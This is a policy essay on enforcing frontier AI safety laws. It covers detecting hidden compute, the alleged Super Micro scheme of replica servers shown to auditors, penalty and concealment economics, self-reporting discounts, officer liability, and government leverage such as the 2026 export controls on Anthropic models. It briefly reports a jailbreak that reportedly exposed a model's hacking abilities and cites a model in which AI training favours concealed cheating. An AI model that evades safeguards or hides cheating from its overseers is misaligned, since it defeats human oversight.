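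A large developer, though, would have little reason to use secret sites to break the law. It already has many chips in known data centres and could hide a training run among its legitimate work there without buying anything. Governments should worry about secret sites if they adopt much stricter limits than today's. Until then, inspectors' time is better spent on unexplained computing in known data centres.

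### The Super Micro case

A register of chips is useful only if someone checks that the chips are where their owner claims. In a criminal case involving Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, prosecutors allege that people used replica machines to deceive both company auditors and a federal inspector. The case concerns export controls, but inspectors enforcing AI safety law would face the same problem.

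The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and that large numbers of the servers then went to China without the required licences. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route in unmarked boxes during a few weeks of spring 2025.

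Super Micro's own compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

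Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that the indictment describes three inspections. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Chang and Sun allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes, which Sun said would take about 100 people and a shuttle bus. During that audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly away enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

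In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared replicas again, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached elsewhere. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the inspector as "Michael", from the buyer's law firm. The prosecutors' evidence includes the defendants' messages and surveillance footage of the preparations.

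Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors announced charges against another alleged conspirator, Shuwei Shao (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive argued that the individuals had deceived the company too, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

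### Checking that a server is real

If the allegations are right, the auditors' main mistake was to count servers without checking the chips inside. A sticker identifies a server only if nobody can move the sticker to another one. Inspectors should switch a machine on, read the serial numbers stored in its chips and compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. They also need to check every site on the same day, or at least keep a central list of the machines they have checked, so that an owner can't show them the same machines twice.

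Serial numbers can be copied, so the inspector should also have the machine run a calculation. The test might require 2.4 × 10^16 operations, which a genuine chip from the earlier example would finish in a minute at 40% of full speed. An old, slow chip would take noticeably longer, and an empty replica could not finish at all. The inspector has to choose the calculation on the spot and keep the machine disconnected from any network, or a faster computer elsewhere could supply the answer.

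Checking whether servers are real needn't take long. If one in ten is fake, testing 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, by the sampling formula from the previous section. If all of them are fake, the first test would reveal it. But the inspector must choose which machines to test and stay in the building while someone unpacks them.

The warehouses were a clue, because AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear and a company that has spent billions of dollars on servers has little reason to leave thousands of them in boxes. Auditors could have asked the buyer which data centre would use the servers, then asked the electricity company whether that site had enough power. The false leases would have been much less convincing if auditors had compared them with the site's electricity bills.

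A live test shows only that the chip exists and works. An inspector of an AI developer would also need the usage records to find out what the chip was computing last month.

### Research that needs few chips

Some proposals go further than today's laws by restricting research into better AI algorithms, since progress in algorithms can cancel out a limit on computing. Accounting for chips would do little to help enforce these restrictions. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 operations in total. The data centre in the earlier example performs that many in 25 seconds.

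No inspector could find every group of eight chips in the world, and a developer could easily hide eight among 100,000. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. A regulator might therefore miss the invention of a new method but still catch a developer trying to use it on a large scale.

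Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on research. Most focus on people and records rather than chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, have AI tools review a company's code for forbidden work, or station auditors permanently at the largest developers, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Scher concedes that some of the 28 methods are not ready to use and that others may be undesirable. Monitoring software on researchers' computers, for example, would be very intrusive.

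Another proposal is to test models for improvements that their developer can't explain. If a new model is much better than its predecessor, and the declared data, computing and known methods don't account for the difference, the developer may have used undisclosed research. The test could work even if inspectors never found the original experiment. But honest developers are often surprised by how good a model turns out to be, so an unexplained improvement only justifies asking for the research records.

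Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier research, few enough that a determined authority could keep track of most of them. Tracking researchers may become less effective, because AI systems are taking over more of the research and a company can copy an AI system far more easily than it can hire another scientist.

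## Setting penalties when most breaches go unseen

Tips, inspections and chip records all make it likelier that a regulator will discover a hidden breach, but a developer may still expect to get away with it most of the time. The penalty then has to make up for the breaches that nobody discovers. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, the fine is *F*, and *p* is the detection probability (the chance that the regulator discovers and proves the breach), the company does better to comply whenever

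*pF* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. If the detection probability is 10%, the fine has to be at least $200 million / 0.1 = $2 billion to deter it. But the EU's AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for this company. The expected fine is therefore at most $150 million, and the developer gains at least $50 million on average by skipping the test. The maximum fine is large enough only if the detection probability is at least 200/1,500, or about 13%.

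Becker suggested that a state could save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since a 10% chance of a $2 billion fine costs a company the same on average as a 20% chance of a $1 billion fine. Bebchuk and Kaplow, in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, found that lower fines and more enforcement may work better when people misjudge the odds. An executive who has never seen a regulator catch anyone might put the risk at 2%, and the fine would then have to be $10 billion to have the same expected cost. A few well-publicised cases would probably correct that mistake better than a larger statutory fine.

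### What the laws provide

The AI Act's maximum fine is the highest of any AI safety law now in force. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

California's maximum penalty is far smaller. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. Legislators had cut the cap from $10 million, as the California Assembly analysis shows. The developer in the example earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The Attorney General could allege several violations at once, but reaching $2 billion would take at least 2,000 of them, and it is unclear from the clause whether each day or each false statement counts separately. New York's limit rises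 to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Several bills in Congress would make penalties grow with each day a violation continues. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the bill's civil penalties at up to $250,000 per violation per day. Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim then tried to force a vote on the bill, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

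The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also override state laws such as SB 53. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. An earlier Warner bill would set a minimum of $100,000 a day for developers that fail to register a model or give the National Security Agency access to it before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes that fine as running only while the model remains available, so it would do little about a model the developer keeps to itself. Each bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

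The table applies each penalty to the developer in the example. It assumes a 10% chance of detection and a single violation lasting three years, a typical duration for the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Total after three years | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | Up to $3 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
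| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Earlier Warner bill | At least $100,000 a day | At least $110 million | At least $11 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | $274 million | $27 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $1.1 billion | At least $110 million |

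None of these would deter a $200 million breach unless officials could prove several violations or a court set a penalty well above one of the minimums. But daily penalties have an advantage over a flat fine, because a developer that has already incurred a flat fine risks nothing more by continuing the breach.

A company that gets caught also loses some of its reputation. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues estimated that American companies that misreported their finances lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But an earlier study by Karpoff and others found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain. Investors and customers punish companies that cheat them, but seem to care less about harm to strangers. A developer could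 therefore expect heavy reputational losses for lying to its customers about security, but perhaps not for hiding a risk to the general public.

### How a larger fine can buy more hiding

In Becker's formula, *p* depends on how hard the state looks. But a developer can lower it by deleting chats, keeping one model away from outside testers or moving awkward discussions to calls. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), the economist Arun Malik showed that when offenders can do this, the best fine may be lower than the highest one available, because a larger fine also gives them more reason to spend money on avoiding detection. If hiding a breach costs *c* and reduces the detection probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a company that has already broken the rule does better to hide it whenever

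(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*F* > *c*.

Suppose the regulator would discover half of the breaches that developers don't try to hide, but only one in ten of those they do. If the fine is $1.5 billion, hiding a breach reduces the expected fine by (0.5 − 0.1) × $1.5 billion = $600 million, so a developer would be willing to spend up to that much on hiding it.

A developer that is still deciding whether to skip the test would spend far less. Its gain is $200 million and the expected fine for a hidden breach is $150 million, so the plan makes money only if hiding costs less than $50 million. The $600 million figure applies to a company that finds itself in breach, perhaps because a manager skipped the test without permission. If legislators doubled the maximum fine, the planned breach would no longer pay, but the company with the disobedient manager would have $1.2 billion worth of reasons to cover it up. (Similarly,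 in Hochberg's model of AI training, a penalty larger than the reward for cheating increases the advantage of concealed cheating over the open kind.)

An obvious answer is an extra penalty for concealment. But the developer would pay it only in the one case in ten that the regulator discovers, so it would have to reach $600 million / 0.1 = $6 billion, on top of the original $1.5 billion. Together they come to 15% of the company's annual revenue. A better chance of catching hidden breaches reduces that figure quickly:

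| Chance of catching a hidden breach | Expected fine | What hiding saves | Extra penalty needed to cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | $600 million | $6 billion |
| 20% | $300 million | $450 million | $2.25 billion |
| 30% | $450 million | $300 million | $1 billion |
| 40% | $600 million | $150 million | $375 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% also deters the planned breach, because the expected fine then exceeds the $200 million gain. Spending on inspectors and whistleblower protection therefore serves both purposes, whereas a larger fine may serve one at the expense of the other.

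The extra penalty is so large partly because the example fines even an unhidden breach at the maximum. Someone who already faces the heaviest penalty risks no further punishment by doing something worse, a problem economists call marginal deterrence. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) discusses it. A fine of $400 million would be enough for an unhidden breach, because 0.5 × $400 million equals the $200 million gain. If the regulator reserved the full $1.5 billion for hidden breaches, a company in breach would expect to pay $200 million if it didn't hide the breach and *p*₁ × $1.5 billion if it did. Hiding stops saving money when *p*₁ reaches 13%, the same figure as before. Below 13%, ignoring the cost of hiding, no combination of fines under the EU's limit can both deter the breach and remove the incentive to conceal it.

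The AI Act tells the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine. It does not list concealment, although officials could treat concealment as making a breach graver. The Commission's guidelines on competition fines name obstruction as a reason to increase the amount. The Commission could publish similar guidelines for AI and reserve the highest fines for developers that hid what they did. This would give a company that has just discovered its own mistake a reason not to alter or delete its logs.

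### Discounts for companies that confess

The company could also report its own breach to the regulator. A self-reporting discount lowers the penalty if it does so before anyone finds the breach. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added this option to Becker's model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They found that it saves the state money, since officials need not search for breaches that companies report, and reduces risk, since a company that confesses pays a known penalty instead of facing a small chance of a huge fine.

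The discount has to be very large to work. The developer in the example faces an expected fine of $150 million if it hides its breach, so it will confess only if the reduced fine is no more than about that amount, a discount of 90%. A 50% discount would leave it paying $750 million, so it would have reason to stay silent. More generally, the share of the fine that a confessing company pays can't be larger than *p*, so a 50% discount attracts only companies that think they will probably get caught.

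Such a low price for confessing doesn't deter breaches. The developer could skip the test, earn its $200 million, confess, pay $150 million and keep $50 million. Breaches are no more attractive than before, though, because a company that stays quiet expects to pay the same amount. If the regulator also took away the $200 million, the developer would have no reason to confess. A higher detection probability solves this too, because at 20% the regulator can charge up to $300 million for a confession, more than the developer gained.

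The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy offers a penalty discount that suits accidental breaches better than planned ones. A company that finds a violation through a systematic search, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty entirely, but the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if the authorities had recently taken an enforcement measure against them. Companies seem to report violations when they feel watched, as the formula predicts.

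A regulator can undermine its discount for self-reporting by being too lenient with companies it catches. In 2017 the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million to settle a British bribery case. It had not reported itself, but the judge still approved a 50% reduction in the penalty because the company had cooperated fully once the investigation began. If the developer in the example could count on similar treatment, it would expect to pay only 0.1 × $750 million = $75 million for keeping quiet, and the regulator would have to lower the penalty for confessing to that level. Cooperation after being caught deserves some reward, since it saves investigators years of work, but the reward should be much smaller than the discount for coming forward.

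The discount should also end when the regulator receives a tip, even if the company doesn't know about it. Otherwise a company could wait for signs of an investigation and confess then.

Neither SB 53's penalty clause nor Article 101 of the AI Act guarantees a lower penalty for developers that report their own breaches. The AI Act requires the Commission to take account of a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice, but this doesn't reward self-reporting. A prosecutor or official could be lenient in a particular case, but lawyers advising a board need something firmer, such as a published percentage reduction.

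### Separate penalties for obstruction

Obstruction is often easier to prove than the breach it was meant to hide. In 2006 European Commission inspectors sealed a room overnight at E.ON Energie, a German energy company, and the next morning found signs that someone had broken the seal. E.ON Energie suggested innocent causes, including vibration and a cleaning product. In 2008 the Commission fined it €38 million, without having to show that anyone had opened the door or taken a document, and the EU courts upheld the fine.

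The European Commission can also punish false answers. When Facebook sought approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced plans to link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Facebook said the errors had not been intentional.

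These amounts, like the fine on International Flavors & Fragrances for deleted messages, are modest because EU competition law limits fines for obstruction to 1% of turnover, compared with 10% for the underlying breach. Suppose an inspector asks for a log that would prove a breach. If the company hands it over, it pays the fine *F*. If it withholds the log, and officials have a probability *q* of finding out, it expects to pay *q*(*F* + *O*), where *O* is the fine for obstruction. Withholding pays whenever

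*q* < *F* / (*F* + *O*).

With fines of 10% and 1% of turnover, the company can expect to pay less by withholding the log unless the chance that officials find out is above 91%. The AI Act is better designed because the 3% limit in Article 101 applies equally to a breach of the Act, a misleading answer to an information request and a refusal to give officials access to a model. If the Commission can impose two maximum fines on the same developer, withholding lowers the expected fine only when the chance of discovery is below 50%.

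That requirement is still hard to meet when officials may not know that the log exists. If *q* were 10%, the obstruction fine would have to be nine times the fine for the breach, or $13.5 billion for the developer in the example. When officials can show that a required record is missing, an adverse inference avoids the need for such a large fine. It lets a court impose the original fine straight away, so the developer gains nothing by withholding the log.

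A company can also pay a one-off fine and still withhold the log. In competition cases, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day that it fails to answer, which would be almost $7 million a day for the developer in the example. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in passing but does not set an amount. However, the Commission's procedural rules allow it to reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that lies to end an investigation may face it again.

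American federal law is harsher. Knowingly making a false statement to the federal government can lead to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can lead to twenty. But these offences concern federal matters, and the frontier AI laws now in force are state laws, so a developer that misleads California's Office of Emergency Services about an incident would not normally commit either offence.

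### Making officers personally liable

SB 53 and Article 101 both fine only the company. Shareholders bear most of the cost, and the manager who hid the breach may have collected a bonus and left by the time anyone finds out. Research on misconduct meant to benefit an employer suggests that self-interest is a stronger motive than loyalty, so a penalty on the manager should deter more per dollar than one on shareholders.

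One British example is the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online platform to name a senior manager responsible for its reply to an information request. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving false information, the manager also commits one unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it, and can be imprisoned for up to two years. Naming the manager in advance solves a common problem, that after a false answer everyone involved says somebody else was responsible.

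Since 2016, British banks have had to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decided to ban him from senior posts in finance because he had approved a letter from Barclays that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley contested the decision, but in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the fine at about £1.1 million. An AI developer's chief executive who signs a letter about a failed safety test is in a very similar position to Staley, though regulators have used these powers against few people.

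Personal fines do little if the company pays them. The FCA forbids banks to reimburse staff for the fines it imposes or to insure against them, and a law on AI would need the same ban. Without it, an engineer with millions of dollars in equity could treat a personal fine as a business expense.

Executives can try to escape personal liability by avoiding knowledge of breaches. If the law punishes only those who knew about a breach, a cautious executive will tell the safety team to fix problems without reporting them to management. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because it criminalises only *wilful* violations of an emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the maximum sentence at ten years. An executive who has arranged not to hear what engineers do after such an order may be hard to convict.

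Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes directors liable when a company's offence results from their "neglect", as well as when they agreed to it. A regulator has applied a similar standard to technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready, though nobody accused him of deceit. An executive at an AI developer who accepts a research team's assurance that a model is safe, and never asks for the test results, could be liable on the same basis.

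Companies can also avoid learning about their own breaches. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that investigates itself creates evidence the state can use against it. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has hidden a breach from its directors, and that an internal inquiry would leave records that raise the chance of detection from 10% to 30%. The inquiry then adds 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) × $1.5 billion = $60 million to its expected fines, so the directors may prefer not to look. A self-reporting discount corrects this if it is large enough, and so does a duty to search, such as the certificate described earlier in which an officer confirms having reviewed every alert.

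Personal liability can make breaches harder to detect. In the experiments on whistleblowing, loyalty mattered mainly when the offender was a friend or relative. Colleagues who would report a breach that costs the company money may keep quiet if it could send a friend to prison, and the friend has more reason to hide it well. Prison is probably best reserved for lying to officials and destroying evidence, which people can easily avoid doing. For a missed test or a late report, a ban from senior jobs or the loss of a bonus is enough.

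### Punishing honest mistakes

Larger penalties also fall harder on companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose a regulator wrongly fines a compliant developer with probability *e*. That developer expects to lose *eF* even though it obeyed the rule, so obeying saves it less than Becker's formula suggests. It now does better to comply only if

(*p* − *e*)*F* ≥ *G*.

If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching a breach and a 2% chance of wrongly fining an honest developer, the fine needed to deter a $200 million gain is $2.5 billion, up from $2 billion if it made no such mistakes. An honest developer of the same size would expect to lose $50 million (0.02 × $2.5 billion). It might respond by reporting every trivial event or writing too vaguely to be accused of lying.

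Existing laws give developers some protection. SB 53 has its good-faith exemption, and the AI Act requires the Commission to show that a breach was intentional or negligent. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These procedural rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

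A regulator can reduce the harm further by reserving the largest fines for cases with evidence that honest companies rarely produce, such as an altered log, a second set of test results or a message telling staff what not to write down. Compliant companies sometimes lose records, so a missing file alone should lead to a small fine that the company can pay without contesting it. Fining companies for every missing record would also show the regulator which developers keep losing them.

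### Companies that cannot pay or cannot be spared

A company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It could easily apply to AI developers, which can have enormous revenue and still lose money because they spend so much on chips. If the developer in the example could raise only $1 billion before going bankrupt, a $2 billion fine would deter it no more than a $1 billion fine. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, neither fine would deter a breach that gained it more than $100 million.

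The law professor John Coffee proposed a way round this in 1981. The company would pay in newly issued shares, which the state could sell or put into a fund for victims. A developer worth $600 billion could pay $6 billion by increasing its number of shares by about 1%, without closing a data centre or dismissing anyone. The cost would fall on all shareholders, including any employees who own shares and hid the breach. The state should sell the shares quickly, because a government that owns part of a developer has a financial interest in not finding further breaches.

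Paying in shares doesn't help when the government is afraid to damage the company at all. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstruction over the shredding of documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Prosecutors became more cautious about charging large companies and settled with more of them instead. If a government relies on one developer's models to defend its own networks, that developer can expect similar caution, and no maximum fine will deter it much until the government has another supplier.

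## Using market access, contracts and licences as leverage

A government that can't deter a developer with fines may still control something the developer wants, such as permission to sell a model, export it or power a new data centre. This kind of pressure finally made Volkswagen confess. Regulators didn't have to prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because the company needed their approval to sell its 2016 cars.

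### Conditions and punishments

To punish a developer, the state has to discover and prove a breach. If the state instead makes compliance a condition of market access, a contract or a licence, the developer has to prove compliance first, so a missing test result counts against the developer.

The developer in the previous section could gain $200 million by skipping a safety test, and its expected fine was at most $150 million. Suppose it also needs official approval to release the model, which would earn $2 billion in profit over a year, and must submit the raw test results. If it skips the test, it has to forge them. Let *m* be the chance that officials accept the forgery and *B* the value of approval. The developer does better to run the test whenever

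(1 − *m*)*B* ≥ *G*.

Even if forgeries fooled officials 90% of the time, the developer would gain nothing on average by skipping the test, because a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million.

This is Becker's formula in different notation, so deterrence still depends on someone spotting a false document. But officials examine every application, whereas nobody may ever look for a hidden breach. The developer's potential loss also doesn't depend on a legal maximum or on how much cash it has.

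The loss is much smaller if a developer caught forging results can simply run the test and apply again. Suppose the delay costs it three months of sales, worth $500 million, and that forgeries succeed 80% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million, so the developer would do better to forge the results.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make the loss larger when it finds that a company has submitted false data, by suspending review of the company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. It did this in 2009 to applications that relied on an Indian factory owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. In 2008 it had already blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs because of manufacturing failings at two factories. American law lets officials refuse a shipment that merely *appears* to break the rules. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary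 pleaded guilty only in 2013, when it agreed to pay $500 million.

The Ranbaxy case also shows that a dishonest company can win official approval when officials check a condition only on paper. The FDA had approved some of Ranbaxy's drugs based on the factory's data. A former executive, Dinesh Thakur, contacted the agency in 2005 and helped it discover the falsification.

Conditions also cost honest developers money. A 30-day review would cost the developer in the example about $164 million in delayed profit, nearly as much as it could gain by skipping the test. The developer would be tempted to call a new model an update, or to keep it for internal use, which needs no approval. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that pre-release checks will always face commercial pressure to finish quickly. She would rather assess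 the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. That would also cover models that a developer never sells.

Either approach needs staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, has a budget of $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI plan (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). An office that small would either delay every release or approve models without looking closely.

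### What a government can withhold

| Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Reversible? | Cost to the state | Proof of a breach needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale in the EU | AI Act | Potentially fast for interim measures, which are untested | Yes, unless the model's weights are public | Businesses and public bodies lose a useful model | An apparent breach is enough for an interim ban |
| Export permission | US export-control law | Hours | Yes, by letter | Lost foreign sales, and lost access for allies and foreign staff | No |
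| Public contracts | Procurement and supply-chain security law | Immediate for new purchases, months to remove software in use | Yes, but switching twice is expensive | The state loses the product | No, though formal exclusion needs a finding of risk |
| Chips | Export law for sales abroad; a domestic licence would need a new law | Months, because developers keep the chips they have | Yes, but not the lost time | Slower domestic AI development | No, if buyers need a licence |
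| Power and permits | Mostly state and local law | Months or years | Partly | Lost investment and local tax | Not to refuse a new permit, but usually to revoke one |

Control over chips gives governments the most promising leverage over a developer that hides internal work, because the developer needs chips whether or not it releases anything. Just Security proposes that governments require a licence before any training run above a set size begins and make access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. The US government already has broad power over chip exports, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a licence for domestic training.

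Power and pollution permits give governments much weaker leverage, because officials can usually refuse a permit only for reasons in the law that created it. The health department in Memphis could consider how xAI's turbines would affect the air, but not whether xAI had told the truth about its models. A legislature could, however, require large data centres to install tamper-resistant meters as a condition of connecting to the grid, which would help inspectors account for their computing.

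Public contracts can also make a hidden breach easier to punish. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle a claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. Brian Markus, the former employee who brought the case, received $2.61 million. Before buying AI models, a federal agency could require developers to certify that they had carried out the outside audits promised voluntarily in the White House accord. A developer that knowingly made a false certification to get paid would then risk the same damages.

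### Interim bans in Europe

The European Commission has an emergency power to keep a model off the market. To use it, the Commission needs a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning evidence that would establish the breach if nobody rebutted it, but it doesn't have to prove the breach. The power therefore falls between a condition of market access and a punishment.

A well-hidden breach leaves no such evidence. But refusing an information request, or answering it misleadingly, is also punishable under the Act, so the Commission could argue that a false answer is itself the apparent breach. It would still have to show that the danger was urgent. No court has ruled on this argument.

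An Italian case suggests that a temporary ban can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages. The authority did not finish its investigation until December 2024, so waiting to prove its case could have left Italians using the unchanged service for another twenty months.

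That speed is dangerous if officials are wrong. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer can see the case file only after receiving preliminary findings, which come later than an interim ban. The clause on interim measures also sets no limit on how long a ban may last. EU competition law requires interim measures to have a fixed term, which the Commission can renew if necessary, and the AI rules should too.

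### The export controls of June 2026

American officials used a faster form of leverage in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for advanced models, including government access up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department effectively imposed a licence on two models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it received a letter on 12 June directing it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the country. Anthropic shut off both models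 for everyone. According to Axios, it had 90 minutes to do so.

Amazon had prompted this by telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might expose its hacking abilities. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its own models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It believed the method mainly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, which other companies' models could also do. The government has not published evidence that would settle the point.

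Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it restored access on 1 July. Later that month Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

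OpenAI went through a similar process without a government order. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release, then released it widely in July after negotiations. It had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best models in an evening. Sam Altman called the process productive, and the White House told reporters that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. By October, an analysis in Lawfare was describing the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

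These events are strong evidence that a government can make a developer act within hours without alleging any breach. They are weaker evidence that such pressure works against concealment, because officials had already learned of the jailbreak from another company and Anthropic knew roughly what it had to fix. If a developer were hiding a failed test, suspending its model would hurt the developer, but officials still would not know what to ask for. Suspension would work better if the government restored access only after the developer had produced specific records and let inspectors check them.

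### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic through its power to choose suppliers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

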